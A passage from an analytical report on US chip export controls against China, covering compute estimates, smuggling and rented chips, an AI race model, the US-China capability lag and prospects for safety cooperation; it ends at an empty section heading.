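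Japan spent fifteen years trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, but China could still cut off its supply. After China cut its rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan invested $250 million in Lynas and eventually reduced its total demand for rare earths by 30%. Yet when China restricted exports for Japanese military uses in January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, supplies of rare earths and gallium fell to "near zero", according to a Reuters report that Global Rift cites. However, Japan acted largely alone, and more countries are now paying for alternatives.

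Stockpiles could reduce China's leverage sooner than new factories would. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a one-year reserve for all countries outside China at about $200 million. Hyundai and Kia already hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid models. In the example above, a one-year reserve would leave the United States exposed for six months instead of 18, cutting China's leverage by two-thirds.

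## Do chip controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Chip controls probably do speed up China's own chip industry, but so far they have taken much more computing power away from China than they have led it to build. They gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. But separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips those companies can make, and in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

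The damage to American leverage may be harder to undo. When the United States began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, the Chinese government discouraged companies from using the chip domestically, so an offer to sell is no longer enough to keep China dependent on American chips.

### Would China have done this anyway?

Chip controls may defeat themselves by sending Nvidia's Chinese customers to domestic rivals, which can't improve much without demanding users. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia because its chips are faster and because they have written their programs for CUDA, its software platform. Epoch AI explains how the controls could help Huawei improve its software. Developers who run large models on Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, and Huawei can then fix them. As Ascend improves, more companies can manage without Nvidia,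 so a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips becomes weaker.

The usual reply is that China wanted self-reliance long before October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that it was already a priority in the national plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025. The first plan began even before the American action against ZTE in 2018.

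If the controls are the main cause, Chinese companies should turn to domestic suppliers soon after each new restriction and turn back when the United States relaxes it. If Chinese policy is the main cause, the shift to domestic suppliers should continue whatever the United States does.

Jin and colleagues tested part of this in software by counting how often developers "forked" (copied in order to modify) projects related to large language models before and after major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The gap of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The gap was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute.

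This is evidence of a reaction to the controls, but it concerns open software, not chips. Chinese companies were also releasing popular open models in the same years, which would have attracted Chinese developers anyway. Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association and don't claim the controls caused the change.

Chip purchases suggest that Chinese companies looked for other foreign supplies first. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, according to Epoch AI, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and others moved more of their training to data centres in Southeast Asia after the restriction on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training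 run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

China's government has pushed harder for Chinese chips than its companies have. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a network that would run on 80% Chinese chips, with a target date of 2028. Most likely, China's leaders had chosen self-reliance before 2022, and the controls then gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

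### How many chips can China make?

Epoch AI's estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | About 1 million, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Nearly 100 million |

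Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's CANN software uses the hardware less efficiently than Nvidia's CUDA does.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached almost the same ratio with more generous assumptions. It assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still estimated that Huawei's output would have only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. On these estimates, Huawei would fall further behind even while doubling its production, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

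Memory is the main obstacle. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and the rest depend on smuggling or on the old stockpile, which should run out this year. Factory capacity for the processors is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them in its baseline forecast.

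Chinese memory makers are expanding fast. CXMT, the largest, may raise the number of wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which this growth continues and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be far more than Huawei makes now, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

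China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the total supply from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers at 3.5 million AI chips this year, more than double last year's output, against demand for over five million. About a million of the 3.5 million come from factories abroad.

Have the controls created more compute than they removed? Make the assumption that is worst for the controls, that without them no Chinese company would have made any AI chips at all. The average Nvidia chip this year is worth 3.9 H100s, so the computing power of Huawei's whole output would take

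$$\frac{880{,}000}{3.9} \approx 226{,}000 \text{ Nvidia chips}$$

These would cost about $9 billion at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for Nvidia's B300. If other Chinese chips are as powerful as Huawei's on average, matching all 3.5 million would cost about $21 billion. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could together invest $104 billion this year, according to China Money Network. With free access to Nvidia's chips, they could have spent about a fifth of that budget to buy as much compute as the entire domestic industry makes.

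The true break-even point is higher, because China already recovers some of what the controls took away by smuggling and renting chips. But assuming that China would have made no chips without the controls greatly overstates how much of its production they caused. The controls still deny China more than they have led it to produce.

Foreign chipmakers are ahead of Chinese ones mainly because the United States and its allies restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China can make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. A country that withheld chips but sold the machines would give Chinese factories both the customers and the means to serve them. Machine controls create the same incentive for Chinese toolmakers, but because toolmaking is further up the supply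 chain, a domestic industry should take longer to appear.

### Where does China's compute come from?

Chinese chips are taking over the Chinese AI chip market. Nvidia had 66% of that market in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

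But sales inside China are a poor measure of dependence because Chinese companies also use chips they bought years ago, smuggled in or rented abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that China will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Jeong (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports the institute's breakdown by source. The last column shows what the United States could still do about each source.

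| Source | Share of China's compute | What could the United States cut off? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 24% | The existing supply, through rules on data centres |
| Smuggled chips | 22% | New deliveries only |
| Chinese chips and legal imports | 54% | New imports, and some of the machines and parts that Chinese factories need |

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise puts smuggled and rented chips at almost half of the total.

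The institute expected China's compute to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with nearly a third (2.8 million) rented. American-designed chips would still supply about 65% of the total, according to ServerNews. These forecasts assume that trends from before the November 2026 remote-access rule continue, so the figure for rented compute is probably now too high.

The institute's figures for smuggling are harder to reconcile. The Straits Times reports that the institute expects smuggled chips to make up 7% of the total at the end of 2027, which would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents. But the institute's figure for this year is 22%, or about a million, and smuggled chips don't disappear within a year. The 7% may count only chips that arrive during 2027.

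Other estimates suggest that the total is about right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. According to ServerNews, the Chinese industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaflops (one exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, its figure equals 2.2 million H100s. Six more months of growth at the same rate would bring it to 3.7 million, close to the institute's total of 3.6 million without rented chips. The match may be partly luck, because the ministry may not count every smuggled chip.

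Trade records give independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The remote-access rule has already shown how much some Chinese developers rely on rented chips. Jeong reports that Z.ai has struggled to develop a model it planned to release in November. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad. Neither company could get enough Chinese chips to fill the gap.

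### Getting more from fewer chips

A company that can't buy more chips can try to get the same result with less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a few of a model's internal values for a new task.

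Huawei has made similar compromises in hardware. It connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a product due this quarter. It also sells two versions of the Ascend 950. The version with slower memory processes the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the version with scarce high-bandwidth memory generates the answer.

The controls are only one reason for this efficiency. Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese AI companies lack capital as well as compute, and that their government wants efficient models that many industries can adopt. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, also mentions tight financing. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress gives distillation much of the credit for Chinese progress.

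Efficiency helps China less in a contest with the United States than it seems to, because most Chinese labs publish their models and American companies can apply the same methods to many more chips. Publication matters more for safety than the contest does. If scarcity leads researchers to find methods that need a tenth of the compute, and they publish those methods, every government and company needs fewer chips to reach a dangerous capability. Any limit on AI based on the number of chips or operations then has to become stricter to have the same effect.

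### The H200 episode

People who want to sell chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese developers on CUDA and deprive Huawei of customers. The United States tested this idea in January 2026, when it began considering H200 licences case by case. In March, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had licences and Chinese orders and was restarting production.

The shipments then stalled at Chinese customs. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China's government had told technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia chips to their operations abroad. The American licences required buyers to use the chips only in China, so a company could not obey both governments. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and left such sales out of its forecast.

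This is strong evidence that the United States cannot restore China's dependence just by offering chips. The companies wanted the chips, but their government preferred to save the orders for Chinese suppliers. China's import policy now protects Huawei from Nvidia much as the American controls did, so lifting the controls would not remove that protection.

But China still allowed companies to use Nvidia chips abroad, where Chinese chips could not replace them. Companies also pre-ordered more than two million units of the RTX Pro 5500, an upcoming Nvidia workstation chip that can do simpler AI work, although China Money Network reports that regulators are questioning whether the companies need them. Whether China accepts American chips seems to depend on whether it has a tolerable substitute.

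The American condition also hurt sales, as without it Chinese companies might have bought H200s for their data centres abroad. And the offer came after more than three years of controls, including the H20 restriction that the United States reversed within months. That history gave Chinese buyers good reason not to rely on American chips again. Uninterrupted sales since 2022 might have kept China dependent on them, at least for longer, but we can't tell from this episode.

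Selling China better chips would also give it much of the computing performance that the controls are meant to deny. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the relaxed policy could shrink the performance gap between the best unrestricted chip and the best one China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The United States would accept that smaller gap in return for China's dependence on American chips, which China's government is determined to end.

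### What would a later safety agreement lose?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, and the penalty for breaking the agreement were losing access to foreign compute, the strength of that penalty would be limited by how long it takes to find a substitute. This time is the *T* in the previous section's formula for leverage.

Huawei would need nearly three years to replace the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China might have rented by the end of 2027, if it produced chips at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2028 with Chinese memory only. In the optimistic case for 2030, it would need two to three months. A government thinking of breaking the agreement would fear losing the rented chips much more in the first case than in the second.

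Even today, a very strict agreement could not rely on the penalty of cutting off China's chip imports. By the earlier arithmetic for the remote-access rule, about 290 H100s could reach the proposed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, and Huawei's output this year is equivalent to about 3,000 times that many. Cutting off imports could slow the largest Chinese projects, but only inspectors could tell whether somebody was running a forbidden project using a few hundred chips.

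When China makes its own chips, inspectors' work also gets harder, because other governments can count SMIC's chips only if China lets them. If an agreement began while China still imported most of its chips, inspectors could start from a fairly complete list of what it had. After years of domestic production, they would have to trust China's own records or search for hidden stocks.

Some leverage would last longer, because Chinese factories still can't get the best lithography machines. An offer to supply those machines could be worth more to China than an offer of finished chips, but it would be riskier, because China would keep the machines if the agreement later collapsed.

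Suppliers can switch off access to rented chips at any time. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The United States would therefore have been able to threaten to cut off their access well into the 2030s. The remote-access rule uses up that leverage now to deny China compute in the short term. If the denied customers turn to Huawei, the United States can't regain the leverage by reopening the data centres to them.

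## Do compute restrictions make an AI race more dangerous?

Compute restrictions could make an AI race safer by giving the leader time to be careful, or more dangerous by convincing the target that it must catch up whatever the risks. In a well-known model of such a race, restrictions make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase hostility.

So far there is little evidence for either story. China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and the United States shows few signs of using its lead for safety. The lead is also short. By one measure, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American one in early December 2026. The leading American company also has close competitors at home, so slowing China does not by itself allow American companies to slow down.

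### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

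Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to that team. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Hostility here means fear of the other side's victory, so a government could be furious about a trade dispute and still have a low *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

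$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

The formula comes from the follower's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The leader can add precautions until these values are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it.

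### Spending a lead and losing it

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.30 and hostility is 0.6. The leader's safety is 0.30/0.6 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A compute restriction then slows the follower and increases the lead to 0.45. If hostility stays the same, the leader can raise its safety to 0.75 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

But the restriction may also convince the follower that the leader would use powerful AI to keep it weak forever. If hostility rises to 0.9, the leader has to cut its safety back to 0.5, because the lead and the hostility have both grown by half and their effects cancel out.

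The outcome is worse if the leader doesn't notice the change and keeps its safety at 0.75. Letting the leader win is now worth only 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 to the follower, while overtaking is worth almost 0.30. The follower therefore cuts its safety to just under 0.30 and wins the race, with about a 70% chance of disaster.

| | Lead | Hostility | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
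| No restriction | 0.30 | 0.6 | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| Longer lead, same hostility | 0.45 | 0.6 | Leader | 0.75 | 25% |
| Longer lead, more hostility | 0.45 | 0.9 | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| The same, but the leader doesn't notice the hostility | 0.45 | 0.9 | Follower | 0.30 | 70% |

This example uses invented numbers, but it shows that a sender can do harm by misjudging how its target sees a restriction. The sender gains nothing if it correctly expects more hostility, and ends up with more risk than it started with if it overlooks that hostility.

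### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. Each team draws its capability from between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all *n* teams choose the same safety:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

When μ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

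| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. Information about rivals' capabilities also usually adds risk, because a leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions. But when hostility between teams is low and skill matters little, a race in which every team knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability.

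AI companies publish test scores and sell access to their models, so the real race is closest to the last column. A restriction could reduce the number of teams by making it too hard for some Chinese companies to compete. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the top. If one Chinese company drops out, another may replace it.

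### What each claim assumes

Supporters of controls can use the model to back Aschenbrenner's argument that a longer lead allows more caution. In the model, a leader with a longer lead is automatically more cautious, because it knows how dangerous its choices are and gains nothing from a disaster. A real leader might underestimate the danger, or use the time to build something more powerful.

The restriction must also widen the leader's gap to the second team in any country, because that gap limits how cautious the leader can be. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53. Without Kimi, Anthropic's lead would have been five points instead of three. Slowing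 China further would not have widened that lead, because OpenAI and Google would still have been five points behind.

The United States would therefore have to slow all its AI companies at once, through regulation or an agreement among them, to use a national lead to develop AI more cautiously. The model leaves out this need for coordination because it treats each team as a single decision-maker. A government that ran all American AI development as one project would fit the model better.

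Critics of controls argue that restrictions signal hostility and convince the target country that it must race. This would require the target to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a lasting advantage, and to see the restrictions as a sign of how the country imposing them would use that advantage. The critics also need to show that the target would not have raced anyway.

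The target must also be able to race. A restriction may make a country want to race more but leave it less able to, because it can't easily run more or larger experiments when it is short of chips. It can still save time and compute by testing its models less, and domestic chips and more efficient methods would gradually give it other ways to speed up.

Both claims can be true, since a restriction can increase the lead and the hostility. The dispute is then about which grows more, and whether the leader uses its larger lead.

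### How long is the American lead?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which only their developer can run. For each open-weight release, Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released.

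Other estimates are mostly longer. They include one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, general ability | 3 months |
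| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, several kinds of test | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and the best closed models, hacking ability | 4–7 months |

The figures differ partly because they cover different models and dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the Chinese models that the two governments tested. Results also depend on the skill tested. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

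Some reports describe the two countries as nearly equal. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the same difference in score may take weeks to close on one test and a year on another. On Raschka's index, Kimi's three-month lag corresponds to a score 8% below the leader's.

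None of these estimates can include models that companies haven't released. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is longer than estimated.

The US lead over China seems to have shrunk over the past two years despite chip controls. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months for the recent models. But the lead might have shrunk faster without controls. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and the controls are one reason for that difference. This large advantage in compute has so far produced only a small lead in time, but that doesn't prove the controls have failed.

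The lead may now grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both mention a possible lag of nine months. They attribute it to both chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation, so even if the forecast is right, chip controls would explain only part of the lag.

Moonshot expects to release models more slowly if it loses access to compute abroad, which would have a similar effect. On Raschka's measure, Kimi's lag grows by a day for each day without a better open model. Six months after Kimi's release, the lag would be about eight months, and after a year it would be about fourteen, unless another company released a better open model first.

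### Does the United States use its lead for safety?

American officials and companies have often used competition with China as an argument against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In its advice to the government that year, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

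In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters made the same argument, warning that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it did not become law.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to. Despite his confidence in that lead, he played down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that a lead does not naturally produce caution. A longer lead might still weaken the case against regulation, because opponents could no longer say that China was about to overtake the United States. But Trump's statements suggest that some politicians see a lead mainly as something to protect.

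Company leaders have been more willing to talk about slowing down. The Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (2026) observes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the big three American developers made a show of calling for a slowdown in frontier AI while taking turns to release new flagship models, OpenAI and Anthropic in September and Google in October. A company might have tested its new model thoroughly, so a release doesn't prove carelessness. But these companies were clearly not giving up much of their lead, and competition among them is enough to explain why.

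Abiri objects to racing because technological leads don't last. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safeguards for so brief an advantage. This is a good argument against deregulation, even allowing for the problems with percentages. It also gives reason to doubt that chip controls will make AI safer. If a lead lasts only a few months, a country can use it for extra testing, but not for a long research programme.

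The case for chip controls as a safety margin would be much stronger if the United States linked them to safety requirements. For example, a law could require American developers to use part of any lead for testing and alignment before they trained or released a more capable system. Without such a commitment, the size of the lead is a poor guide to how much it will improve safety.

### Does China believe that it is in a race?

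China competes hard to sell useful AI products, but Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in its public statements or actions that it is racing to build superintelligence before anyone else. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of them probably believe it, while others have a commercial interest in it.

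A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the future balance of power would have good reason to keep its best work secret, so openness is some of the best evidence that the US and China don't expect this. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and Jin and colleagues quote Xi Jinping calling for "openness, cooperation and sharing" at China's main AI conference in 2026.

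This openness has other explanations, though. A company that is behind gives away less by publishing, and attracts developers who might otherwise use an American model. Jin and colleagues also suggest that restrictions made open models more attractive in China because they reduce dependence on foreign technology. So openness is evidence against a secret crash programme, but it doesn't prove that China's leaders are indifferent to who gets ahead.

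Chinese media treat progress in AI as a national contest. China Daily celebrates the narrowing gap, and 佘 presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as an answer to people who thought Chinese models had fallen behind for good. He also treats American accusations of distillation as attacks on China's developers. The coverage expresses pride and suspicion rather than a belief that the first superintelligence will rule the world. But that suspicion makes American calls for restraint less reassuring in China, especially when American companies keep releasing new models.

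The United States looks more like it is preparing to race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government fully committed to winning would be unlikely to do. China could conclude from this record either that the United States is set on winning a race or that it is not.

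There is some evidence that a follower may take fewer precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on hacking and biology, and it refused none of the dangerous requests in either field. This fits the racing model, in which a follower gives up safety for speed, but it is weak evidence that chip controls are responsible, because developers have less reason to build in safeguards when users can download the model and remove them. Refusing dangerous requests is also only one part of safety, and is little evidence of whether developers could keep control of a much more capable system.

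On the public evidence, four years of chip controls have not pushed China into a race for superintelligence. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim. A delayed reaction is still possible, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could still rent large amounts of American-designed compute abroad. If the new rule convinces China's leaders that the United States means to keep them permanently behind, one early sign would be a decision to stop publishing the best Chinese models. In October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to export very large models, which is a small step in that direction.

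Even a modest chance of such a change could matter. Suppose the latest restrictions increase the American lead from three months to nine. In the invented example from the first section, each year of delay removes half a percentage point of catastrophic risk, so six more months would remove 0.25 points. The example also assumes that a Chinese decision to race would add 4 points. On those numbers, and ignoring every other response, the restrictions would do more harm than good if they raised the probability of racing by more than

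$$\frac{0.25}{4} = 6.25\%$$

If the United States used only half of the extra time for safety, the limit would fall to about 3%.

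## Do chip controls prevent cooperation on AI safety?

Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders discussed AI again on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. But nothing they have agreed to so far requires either country to give up much. Chip controls could make it harder or easier to reach an agreement that would, such as a limit on AI development.

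### How controls could get in the way

A country targeted by chip controls can cancel talks in protest. China has cancelled talks over other disputes, and the best-known cases concern Taiwan. In August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited the island, China cancelled or suspended eight channels of contact with the United States, including climate talks and calls between military commanders. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It has not reacted to chip controls in the same way. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, five weeks after the first broad chip controls.

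American and Chinese scientists may lose contact even if diplomats keep talking. When the United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, a large engineering society, barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after American officials explained that the rules allowed peer review, but by then a Chinese computing association had suspended some of its ties with the society. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their main agreement on scientific cooperation, which dates from 1979, but they limited it to basic research and excluded sensitive technologies such as AI. The agreement therefore doesn't support joint work on keeping AI under control.

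Controls could do more lasting damage to inspection. A serious limit on AI would probably need inspectors to count chips, and the country targeted by the controls may suspect them of spying. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States asked for at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government regarded inspection as a cover for espionage and would accept no more than three, so the treaty left out underground tests. China showed a similar suspicion in July 2025. After American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

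Smuggling adds a difficulty that nuclear inspectors did not face. Smuggled chips supply between a fifth and a third of China's compute, depending on the estimate. If China declared all its chips to inspectors, it would reveal the smuggled ones and perhaps the companies that bought them, and the United States could then punish those companies. China would probably want an amnesty before it declared anything.

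### Making chips the price of a deal

Controls also give the target country something to demand in negotiations. In diplomacy, "linkage" means making agreement on one issue depend on another, and it can prevent a deal or make one possible. Suppose that if chip controls ended, the United States would lose 4 units of whatever it values and China would gain 3. The numbers here are invented.

| | Value to the US | Value to China | Result if negotiated alone | Result if linked to ending chip controls |
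|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1 | 1 | Both accept | The US refuses, because 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Limit on AI training | 6 | −2 | China refuses | Both accept: the US gains 6 − 4 = 2 and China gains 3 − 2 = 1 |

If safety measures are linked to chip controls, the two countries lose the incident channel, which both wanted, but gain the limit on training, which China would otherwise have refused. The United States would therefore do best to keep safety measures that require little sacrifice separate from chips, and to offer relief from the controls only in exchange for a major concession.

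This is the strongest argument that restrictions help cooperation, but it depends on three conditions. The United States has to be willing to sell the chips. China has to believe that the controls won't return once it has accepted the limit, and the American reversals over the H20 in 2025 give it reason to doubt that. The chips also have to be worth enough to China. If their value in the example fell from 3 units to below 2, China would refuse the linked deal too.

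The chips the United States now offers may already have little value in a negotiation, because China has kept out nearly all of the H200s its companies were allowed to buy. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that American licences allowed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, or as many as 750,000 in total. China is unlikely to accept a limit on AI in exchange for chips it is turning away. It might accept one for better chips or for chipmaking machines, but the United States has shown no interest in offering those.

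### The talks of 2023 and 2024

The United States and China agreed to their first official talks on AI while the United States was tightening its chip controls. On 18 October 2023, a day after the United States extended its chip rules, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. China thus objected to chip controls in its main statement on how the world should govern AI. Four weeks later, Xi and Biden met in California and still agreed to hold talks on AI.

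The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but produced no joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions. This is the clearest case of China raising chip controls in talks about AI safety, but China complained about the controls without making their removal a condition for cooperation. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

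The United States and China cooperated a little elsewhere. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. On 16 November, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi criticised American technology restrictions at the same meeting but still accepted the statement. The statement had no means of enforcement, and there is no sign that either country had planned to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up anything it wanted. Sixteen days later, the United States issued new chip controls. China responded with its minerals ban but did not withdraw from the statement.

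### Beijing in May 2026

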